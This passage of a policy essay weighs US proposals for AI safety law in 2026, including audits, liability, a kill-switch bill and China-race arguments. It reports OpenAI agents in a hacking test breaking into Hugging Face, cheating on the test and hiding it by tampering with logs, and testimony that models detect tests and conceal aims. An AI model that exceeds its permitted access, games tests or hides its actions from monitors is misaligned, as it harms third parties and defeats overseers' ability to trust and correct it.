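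The coalition letter of September 16, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, contains the fullest version of the argument. Twenty organizations signed it, including Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, along with five individuals. They asked the Senate for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Their best argument was for the audits. They acknowledged that AI companies had become more open, but wrote that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

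The letter's signatories were less careful about broken promises. They wrote that AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again" by releasing products that endanger users. A company can endanger users without breaking any specific commitment, so the charge supports liability or product standards better than it supports penalties for breaking a pledge. The signatories also did not mention competition, although doing so would have strengthened their case for government standards. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, raised it after the accord when he called for regulation, legal liability and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions.

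### The case for self-policing

Speaker Johnson took the opposing view on September 15, saying of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He added that if they wanted to slow down, they should. He thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated, and said a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

Some evidence supports him. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model." Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed embarrassing incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. Companies also know their own systems better than any regulator does. Trump made a similar point when he said the models were too complex for an outsider to examine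 easily. If he is right, the accord's outside auditors will have the same difficulty.

Johnson's advice that developers slow down if they want to does not address the worry about competition. In the earlier example, both developers want to test, but either would risk falling behind by testing alone. They could agree to delay their products, but that might bring an antitrust investigation, and one of them could still break the agreement. Johnson was also arguing against a moratorium, whereas most of the bills before Congress would require testing, disclosure or approval without stopping development.

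A more careful reply is that existing law already provides the penalties. Trump wrote in September that the government had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. David Sacks, one of his advisers, argued that security laws would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at the hearing where Kim spoke that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could be used to hold AI companies accountable. That ban could give a voluntary promise some legal force, because a company that advertises a safety practice it does not follow may be deceiving its customers. It would not help against a company that promised nothing or whose promise was too vague to be false.

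Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, took a position between Johnson's and Kim's. He disagreed with Trump's description of AI fears as a "hoax." He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and what it needed to "have a consequence if people fall outside of those regulations." He said Congress "could codify some of them." Tillis therefore accepts penalties and common standards, and differs from Cantwell mainly over who should write the standards and when Congress should act.

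American electricity companies followed this path. After a blackout in 1965, they set up a council to write reliability standards, which remained voluntary for decades. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that companies had violated the council's standards. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005, and the first mandatory ones took effect in 2007. The industry still drafts them, but a federal commission must approve them and can impose fines. Binding rules can therefore still draw on industry expertise. But the change took nearly forty years and another major blackout, so this example would do little to reassure a legislator worried about irreversible harm.

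### Codes of conduct in the European Union

European negotiators argued over the same question in late 2023. The European Parliament wanted legal duties for the makers of foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities, limits and testing. They would face no penalties at first, but governments could add them later if companies repeatedly broke the code.

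The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in how people use it, so the AI Act should regulate uses rather than the underlying technology. They also objected to imposing untested rules on models that were changing quickly. Industrial policy mattered too. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies trying to compete with much larger American ones, and neither government wanted legal duties to hold its company back.

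Supporters of Parliament's position replied that the problem often starts with the model. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model, for example, cannot inspect the training data or repair a flaw in the model. If the law covered only uses, the firm would still be legally responsible for problems with either. Only the developer can fix the flaw, and a code of conduct without penalties gives the firm no way to make it do so. Parliament's negotiators rejected codes as a substitute for law, and talks on foundation models broke down for a time in November.

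The agreement reached in December included the legal duties Parliament wanted. It also kept a code of practice, but changed its role to filling in the details of those duties. Every provider must document its models. It must also give information to companies that build on them, which answers the small firm's complaint. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they choose to sign the code. Those that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the others must demonstrate it some other way. If the code proves inadequate, the Commission can write common rules itself.

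The three governments won some concessions. Most providers are spared the extra duties for the most capable models, and developers of many open-source models are exempt from part of the paperwork. But the governments lost on the main point, because the Commission can now fine companies that fail to meet their duties. Meta declined to sign the finished code in July 2025, but it still had to comply with the Act. Under a purely voluntary code, it would have had no duties to meet after refusing to sign.

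The European compromise also suggests that industry and government can both shape safety standards, though American politicians often present this as a choice between the two. Elected legislators set the duties behind the code, and independent experts led its drafting, with comments from companies and many others. Tillis could have much of the industry involvement he wants without waiting for companies to finish their own standards.

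### If the rule only codifies a promise

Supporters of binding rules often say that a proposed law would require only what companies have already promised. California's disclosure law, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those that companies promised in Seoul. This argument is useful to legislators because a company that has signed such a commitment will find it awkward to complain that hiring an auditor is ruinously expensive.

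The claim that companies already do what a rule would require also raises the question of what the rule would add. Suppose there are five frontier developers, an annual audit costs $5 million, and four of them already pay for one. A law requiring audits would add only $5 million to the industry's annual costs, rather than the $25 million it would add if none of them were already paying, but all of its immediate benefit would come from the fifth company. A supporter who insists that the law would impose no new costs on any company is therefore close to saying that it would have no effect.

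The better answer is that the law would prevent the four companies from dropping their audits in a bad year or when a rival did. A regulator could also say what an auditor must examine, and could receive the report directly, as Khanna wants. In September a bipartisan group led by Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed having the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Even if those requirements matched current practice exactly, a company that stopped disclosing would face a federal agency as well as bad publicity. Supporters would do better to admit that each of these additions has some drawback.

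Codifying promises has two other risks. Companies may promise less if they expect legislators to turn every pledge into a legal duty. A weak law can also replace a broader promise. The 2023 commitments were to last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Companies could argue that a narrow law on testing had released them from their wider testing promises. The coalition had a similar concern about preemption when it urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

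## The harms and comparisons legislators use

Weak oversight is a reason to pass some law, but legislators usually choose a particular remedy based on the harm they focus on. A legislator worried about hacking may want to make it easier for a bank that loses money to an AI hacker to win a lawsuit. One worried about human extinction is more likely to want a ban, because nobody could sue afterward.

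Legislators responded to the same events in different ways at a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks," wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their agents cause. Blumenthal wanted the federal government to test models, and Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, raised fraud and children's safety. Most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China.

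### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent turned out to run on OpenAI models, including an unreleased one. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it had happened during an internal test of the models' hacking skills, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

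*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports a fuller account that Chris Painter, president of the AI testing nonprofit METR, gave at the hearing. Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs.

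Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had given a simpler account in August in *AI is already too powerful*, saying that the model broke out to find the answer key and "was just trying to finish its homework" (Lieu, 2026). If agents only take shortcuts, a stronger test environment might be a sufficient remedy, but if they also hide what they have done, the developer's own records become less reliable and the case for outside monitoring is stronger.

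Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, and by late September the list of targets included government websites. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, Hawley named the Commerce Department, the Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government. Much of this became public because a company chose to disclose it. Kim warned at the hearing that nobody in government knew the full number of incidents, since companies may never report many of them. The incidents therefore most directly support a duty to report, but legislators have used them to argue for much more.

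Lieu cited the Hugging Face break-in when he introduced his shutdown bill on July 23. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, so its sponsors probably drafted it before they knew of the break-in. By August 6 Lieu was saying that Congress had to pass the bill that year because models were "already doing" unauthorized hacks, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) reported that Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. The incidents gave these legislators much better evidence of danger, but they don't show which of the proposed laws would have prevented them.

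### From a harm to a remedy

**Harm to children.** Roll Call reported that Moody spoke about AI-powered fraud and harm to children, and asked witnesses about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting. These measures suit fraud quite well, because a bank that reports a new scam can help other banks stop it. They suit harm to children less well, because a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice sets off no security alarm. A reporting law would have to define such a conversation as an incident, and somebody would have to notice it.

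When legislators know which use of AI they object to, they can forbid it. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to use a person's likeness to make pornographic images, according to Carrier Management. Such a ban could work without testing frontier models, but it would not address an AI agent that escapes from a test.

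**Job loss.** Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centers (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026, *Meeting the Coming Wave*). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and Sanders ally, has said that AI will turn "a few billionaires into trillionaires" and make millions of Americans poorer (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*).

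Safety testing does little to prevent job losses, because a model that passes every test may replace more workers than one that fails. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill nonetheless counts "a significant erosion" of "healthy labor markets" among the incidents whose risk the Energy Department would evaluate, though it is hard to see how a laboratory could measure that. A moratorium would slow the growth of computing power for every use, but employers could still replace workers with existing models and data centers.

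**Hacking by AI agents.** Hawley argued at the hearing that agents are "a product," and that if a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. He summed this up as "if you break it, you pay for it." He also mocked AI executives for admitting "our product is out of control" and then denying responsibility, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

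Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, are sponsoring the AI Agent Accountability Act as a remedy. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As 葉 describes the bill, an operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowing that an agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

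Hawley spoke of reckless design, but the legal standard for developers seems closer to negligence. Roughly, a reckless company knows about a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent one fails to take reasonable care. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI knew that its agents could hack because it was measuring how well they did it. A court would have to decide whether the test environment was a reasonable safeguard, and the company would no doubt argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to cooperate.

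Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, told the subcommittee that criminal laws that depend on human intent fit autonomous agents badly. He suggested strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which would make the developer liable even if it had been careful. He thought existing law might already cover the OpenAI case but expected "a lot of confusing case law." The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had begun one such case, suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law and asking for an injunction rather than money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

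Liability also does little about hackers who misuse a model and cannot be found. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told the senators how a hacker used AI to attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI steered the hacker toward the utility's controls and tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks. A legislator who started from this case might reasonably fund utilities before writing any rule for AI developers.

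**Weapons.** Blumenthal asked the subcommittee to support the testing bill, which lists "weaponization" of an AI system by foreign adversaries among the risks to evaluate. Testing suits this harm better than liability because a model may be able to help design a weapon before anyone has asked it to, and compensation afterward would be worth little to the victims. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, recommended independent evaluations throughout development. These might also catch problems like OpenAI's before release.

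Concern about weapons can also be a reason to loosen safety limits. At the April roundtable, Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse to let American forces take lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion. The obvious remedy is to give the military more control over the model, which might mean removing a safeguard the developer had added.

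**Loss of control or extinction.** In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that Sanders asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control." His bill with Casar would permanently ban such systems. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy an advanced system.

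If extinction is a serious possibility, a ban is easier to defend than a fine, because no payment or correction could make up for the mistake. But defining what to ban is difficult. The definition Sanders and Casar use in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might have to decide whether some existing models already qualify. Hawley said he was unsure that AI would lead to extinction and was more concerned about the hacks. His position makes liability a sensible choice, since liability only works if people survive to collect damages.

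### Lieu's kill switch

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is a more limited answer to loss of control. It is meant to ensure that people can stop powerful AI systems as companies continue to build them. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in the announcement from Lieu's office.

The bill applies to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually, so they would be much easier to revise than the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A covered company would have to be able to shut its system down and cut off particular users, and would have to report incidents within 15 days. It could face fines of up to $2 million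 a day for breaking these rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a government order. An appeal would not suspend the order.

The bill's definition of an incident covers interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. But it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the attack took place outside the test because it hit the computers of a company that had not agreed to take part. Still, it is odd that the bill leaves this open, since its sponsors present the break-in as a main reason to pass it. Congress could fix this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

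The sponsors' other example, the government's order restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is no better a match for the bill. The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with an export law and had no option between "do nothing" and a shutdown "felt around the world." That is a good argument for giving officials more limited powers, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. But the bill's emergency power applies only once the Secretary finds that an incident "has occurred," and a weakness discovered by researchers would probably not count as one.

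A shutdown order also works only on computers controlled by someone subject to the order. If a thief had copied the model's weights, or the developer had published them, the copies would keep running. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would decide, what a kill switch would turn off, and when using it would be justified. The bill does give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It is vaguer about what happens to a hospital or power company that depends on the model, though it directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems.

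House Democrats have since chosen Lieu to chair their caucus. In late November he wanted Congress to pass the bill in the lame duck session, before newly elected members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Comparisons with other industries

Legislators often defend these remedies by pointing to other products. Lieu notes that subways, power grids and even jet skis have kill switches, and that federal agencies take contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. Casar says advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." Such comparisons make a new rule sound ordinary, but the industries people usually have in mind work under very different rules.

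| Industry | Who tests | Who has to prove what | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government tests some of them | The government must show a defect to force a recall | Manufacturers repair recalled cars for free, and injured people can sue them |
| Medicines | Companies run trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results | The company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it | Companies fund the trials and part of the review, and injured patients can often sue |
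| Aircraft | Manufacturers test their designs under federal supervision | The manufacturer must show that a design meets safety standards before airlines can use it | Manufacturers fund the tests, and crash victims' families can sue them and the airlines |
| Nuclear power | Operators analyze the risks, and federal inspectors work at each plant | The operator must show that a plant is safe before running it | Operators buy insurance and share the cost of a large accident, up to a legal limit |

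The choice of comparison matters because rules like those for cars would let a developer release a model and leave the government to find any fault, while rules like those for medicines would require the developer to satisfy a regulator first. Schiff and Lieu cite many of the same dangers, but Schiff's proposal for approval before release resembles drug regulation.

Car recalls suit defects that investigators can trace to a part. An AI model has no comparable part to replace, and a change that fixes one behavior may alter others. AI is easier to correct in one respect, because a developer can update a model on its own servers for every customer at once, while many owners never bring in a recalled car. But a developer can't update copies that other people have downloaded.

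Responsibility is also harder to divide. One company may train a model, another build an agent on it, and a third tell the agent what to do. Hawley's bill partly addresses this by treating developers and operators separately. His word "product" also matters legally, because American courts have disagreed over whether software is a product under liability law. A 2024 European Union directive explicitly includes software and AI systems as products, and member states must apply the new rules from December 9, 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that U.S. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This would matter to victims of a hack, who may have no contract with the developer.

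**Medicines.** The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and doses, so a trial can measure whether it helps patients with those conditions. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. It also has so many users that rare failures matter. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests. A tester who tries 100,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people send the model a billion requests a day, it will fail this way about 1,000 times a day.

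A drug also has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, but Hobbhahn told the subcommittee that AI models are getting better at recognizing safety tests and may conceal their aims during them. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug. A regulator that required developers to prove their models safe would have to say what evidence could ever meet that burden.

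Aviation is heavily regulated, but the Federal Aviation Administration still relies on company expertise, letting manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticized how the agency had supervised that work. An independent federal board also investigates accidents and publishes their causes, which is close to what Kim found missing for AI. The comparison is weakest on safety standards, because engineers can calculate the load that will break a wing, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and predict everything it will do.

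**Nuclear power.** Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill compares its maximum sentence, 20 years in prison, with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Legislators who think of AI as a weapon will want to forbid it, but companies may produce nuclear power with a license, so legislators who compare AI with a power plant will want inspectors. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies somewhat resembles the inspection of nuclear plants.

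Insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's might also fix a weakness in Hawley's proposal. If an agent from a company worth $200 million did $3 billion of damage, the victims could recover at most about 7 cents on the dollar. A fund that all frontier developers paid into could cover more of the damage, though careful companies would then pay for the mistakes of careless ones. Nuclear inspection would be harder to copy, because a reactor stays in one place and runs on fuel that governments can track, while a model's weights are a computer file that a thief can steal.

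### Job loss in 33 parliaments

These examples don't show how often legislators appeal to each harm. Chueri and Törnberg provide some evidence on this for debates about AI and work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Germany, India and Brazil. They searched the speeches in many languages for terms related to AI and automation, which returned 19,411 speeches, then used a language model to identify 5,317 that connected AI with work.

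The model coded whether each speech described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and what response the speaker wanted. It was not given the speaker's party. Chueri and Törnberg checked its coding against that of human coders. In the main set of 538 speeches, its coding of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the lead coder's 97.8 percent of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on the finer categories.

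Displacement and income insecurity made up 53.1 percent of the threat content. Control over workers accounted for 19.5 percent, falling behind in the AI economy for 14.8 percent and skills gaps for 12.5 percent. These figures are less certain than those from the main coding. The researchers used a computer to group short summaries of the speeches by similarity, then named the groups themselves and merged some that overlapped. They describe the result as exploratory and did not use it to test their hypotheses.

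The study also gives some support to the idea that the harm a legislator emphasizes shapes the remedy they propose. Speakers who described AI mainly as a threat to work tended to favor regulation or restriction, while those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly favored investment and adoption. Party may explain both choices, however, since radical-left speakers usually saw a threat and those on the right usually saw an opportunity. The remedies also matched the harms only loosely. Losing a job or income was the main fear, but compensation for workers made up only 2.3 percent of the proposed responses, and the largest topic within regulation was protecting copyright, creative work and the media.

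The 53.1 percent figure can't show that job loss is a more common argument for AI safety rules than hacking or extinction, because the researchers selected speeches that were about work. A speech about biological weapons would have been left out unless it also mentioned employment. The frequency of an argument also doesn't show whether it persuades voters. The speeches end three months before the Hugging Face break-in. They come only from full sittings, and only from the lower house in parliaments with two chambers, so Hawley's subcommittee hearing would have been excluded whatever its topic.

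## The arguments against binding rules, and the use of China by both sides

Opponents of binding rules seldom deny that AI can do harm. They more often argue that a law's burdens would outweigh the harm it prevented, that the states should not be writing it, or that it would weaken the United States in its competition with China. Most of these objections apply much more strongly to some proposals than to others.

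### Innovation and small companies

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for companies of any size. A $5 million audit would take 10 percent of a company's revenue if it earned $50 million, but 0.05 percent if it earned $10 billion. A rule that applied to both companies would slow the smaller one and protect the larger one from competition. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told House members that American innovators risked "getting squeezed" between European regulation and "excessive state and local mandates." He asked Congress for a moratorium on excessive AI regulation while the country learned more about the technology.

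Europe provides some evidence for this objection. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new apps then fell by half.

Supporters reply that their bills mostly spare small companies. The European law applied to almost any app that handled personal data, whereas the audits in the FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Three yearly audits at $5 million each would add 1.5 percent to that spending. A threshold doesn't fully protect small firms, since a startup that builds on a frontier model has to wait if the model arrives late. Still, the objection is much stronger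 against broad rules on AI use, which many small firms would have to follow, than against safety duties for a handful of developers.

### Fifty sets of state rules

In November 2025 Trump demanded one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes," according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*. PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Altman had told Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation."

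This objection is about who writes the rules, and people who make it often want a federal law. Thierer (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress had to "act promptly" on a national framework. Londono (2026) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, provided it overrides state law.

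Different state rules can be compatible. If one state requires incident reports within 15 days and another within three, a company that reports within three days satisfies both. Complying with both states is impossible only if one requires what the other forbids, although filing similar paperwork many times is also a real expense. The better form of the objection is that when a company follows the strictest state's rule everywhere, that state's legislature has in effect set policy for people who cannot vote it out.

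Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has not passed a federal standard to replace them. IAPP reported that Senator Cantwell called a proposed moratorium on state rules "Section 230 on steroids," referring to the law that shields websites from liability. Beall, of the AI Policy Network, said that if the federal government does nothing and states cannot act either, the country has decided to "prioritize innovation over everything else," according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). His objection applies to a moratorium without a federal standard, but not to a proposal that pairs preemption with a strong federal law.

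### Laws already on the books

Speaker Johnson said in a speech on March 24, 2026, that Congress would "utilize existing structures" to set safeguards without "smothering the whole marketplace with red tape" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026). According to MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has strongly supported a related approach, regulation by sector, in which the agency that oversees medical devices would also oversee AI in those devices, and bank regulators would oversee AI in lending. These regulators already know what can go wrong in a hospital or a bank. A new AI agency would have to learn this, and companies might have to answer to two regulators for the same product.

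This approach doesn't cover a general-purpose model before someone puts it to a particular use. For example, OpenAI's agents weren't part of a medical device or a loan application when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. An agency that waits for AI to enter its sector will also see only part of a problem that appears in several sectors at once. Obernolte's record suggests that the two approaches can coexist, because he also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would impose duties directly on frontier developers.

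### Whether the danger is overstated

Johnson has called the industry's warnings of extinction overstated. A more persuasive version of this objection is that legislators who focus on remote dangers may delay benefits people need now. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, chaired a hearing in March 2026 titled "Less Hype, More Help." Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) reports that one witness, Demetri Giannikopoulos of the medical software company Rad AI, said diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year. If a rule delayed by one year a tool that could prevent 1 percent of those cases, about 8,000 more people would die or be permanently disabled.

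Supporters can accept that arithmetic and ask whether their bill would delay the tool. A specialized program for reading scans would normally use far less computing power than the thresholds in the frontier bills, though the bills might cover a general-purpose model that doctors also used for diagnosis. Another witness at the hearing, Brittany Ng of Siemens, urged lawmakers to distinguish industrial AI from consumer AI, which is a reason to write a rule narrowly. Supporters also don't need to believe that extinction is likely, because they can base the case for reporting and testing on the hacking incidents of 2026.

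### The race with China

The China argument can make each of these costs seem larger, because a delay then looks like a threat to national security rather than a nuisance. Johnson made the argument in full in his March speech to technology executives and investors. He said America would win the AI race if "government resists the siren song of control" and industry became a "patriotic partner." He warned that America's chance to lead would not last indefinitely, and promised to "regulate only where we must." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Cruz as saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations."

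This argument defeats a particular rule only if the rule would slow American developers enough for them to lose their lead, and if losing it would be worse than the harm the rule would prevent. The first condition depends heavily on whether companies can keep working on their next model while they wait. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a testing rule delays each release by a month. If they can train their next model during the tests, every release comes a month late and the lead settles at five months. If they cannot start the next model until the tests end, the delays add up, and the lead is gone after six models. The China argument is therefore strong against a long moratorium by one country and weak against a duty to report incidents, which need not delay anything.

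In the same speech, Johnson himself defended the friction that comes from high standards and asked companies to accept "some minor constraints relative to competitors in foreign countries." He was mainly asking them to invest and keep their technology in the United States, but this would still mean giving up some freedom that foreign rivals have. Other senior Republicans think the country can adopt safety rules and keep its lead. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in September that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead," according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also argued that month that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing the race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race*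 (2026).

Opponents also tend to assume that China will not restrain its developers. At a House hearing in June 2025, the defense analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks in China, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. But China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, including security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that public support for AI regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Neither fact proves that Chinese laboratories will slow down, because the Chinese rules deal largely with political content and the government does not have to follow public opinion.

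### One phrase, many policies

By early 2026 politicians were citing the AI race with China so often that Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried the words were losing their force. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, published that April, describes how lawmakers had used the race to defend a range of policies. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, cited it while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Kentucky Republican, used it to call for more coal. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, used it to attack the Trump administration for allowing some AI chips to be sold to China, and proposed tighter limits.

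Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that politicians used the story of a race to "unlock" other policies. He said people should judge those policies on their merits. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that it was an "open secret" in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

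Chip export controls are binding rules, and politicians who oppose safety duties often support them. The race with China can therefore be an argument for or against regulation, depending on whom the regulation slows down. Limits on chip sales may cost American chipmakers revenue, but supporters expect them to hurt Chinese AI developers more. Supporters of safety duties have a harder task because their rules mainly restrain American companies, so they have to explain why those restraints might help the United States compete.

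### How supporters turn the race around

**An accident would set the country back.** At the June 2025 hearing, held by the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values." Mahnken replied that he worried more about the country moving too slowly. Beall, however, argued for some early rules. He said the country lacked nuclear power largely because of a "regulatory overcorrection," and that modest federal guardrails on AI now could prevent an overreaction later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that without rules in place, an accident or misuse would lead to "really, really extreme overregulation."

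A disaster would plausibly produce harsher laws than legislators would write calmly, but nuclear power is an awkward example for the argument that regulating early avoids this. The federal government had licensed American reactors for more than two decades before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and orders for new ones had already collapsed by then. Early regulation prevented neither the accident nor the stricter rules that followed. The argument works only if a proposed AI rule would make an accident substantially less likely.

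Beall also told the committee that Chinese military researchers buy, steal and download American technology and turn it into weapons. If a company spends a year building a better model and a thief copies its weights, the company quickly loses its lead over the thief. Even a legislator who cares only about beating China therefore has reason to require strong security at frontier developers.

This reasoning doesn't support every safety duty, and it can count against some. A company that published too much about its defenses would help thieves. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand model weights for testing, which could give spies another place to steal them from. Sponsors of such a bill would need to show that the government could protect the weights it collected.

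Beall's most distinctive argument was that the United States is in two races. The first is a commercial and military competition with China, which he thought America should win, partly through deregulation and faster adoption of AI. The second is a race toward artificial superintelligence, in which he saw humanity competing against time and its own creation. He said no country could win the second race, so governments should concentrate on surviving it. He recommended a narrow dialogue with China on superintelligence and suggested a treaty if each side could verify that the other was complying.

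Beall thus gave legislators a way to support safety measures without sounding indifferent to China. But both races involve the same companies, chips and, perhaps, models. If a company's best commercial product is also the closest it has come to superintelligence, a government can't speed up one while slowing down the other. It would have to decide which abilities or experiments were too dangerous and check that neither country was pursuing them.

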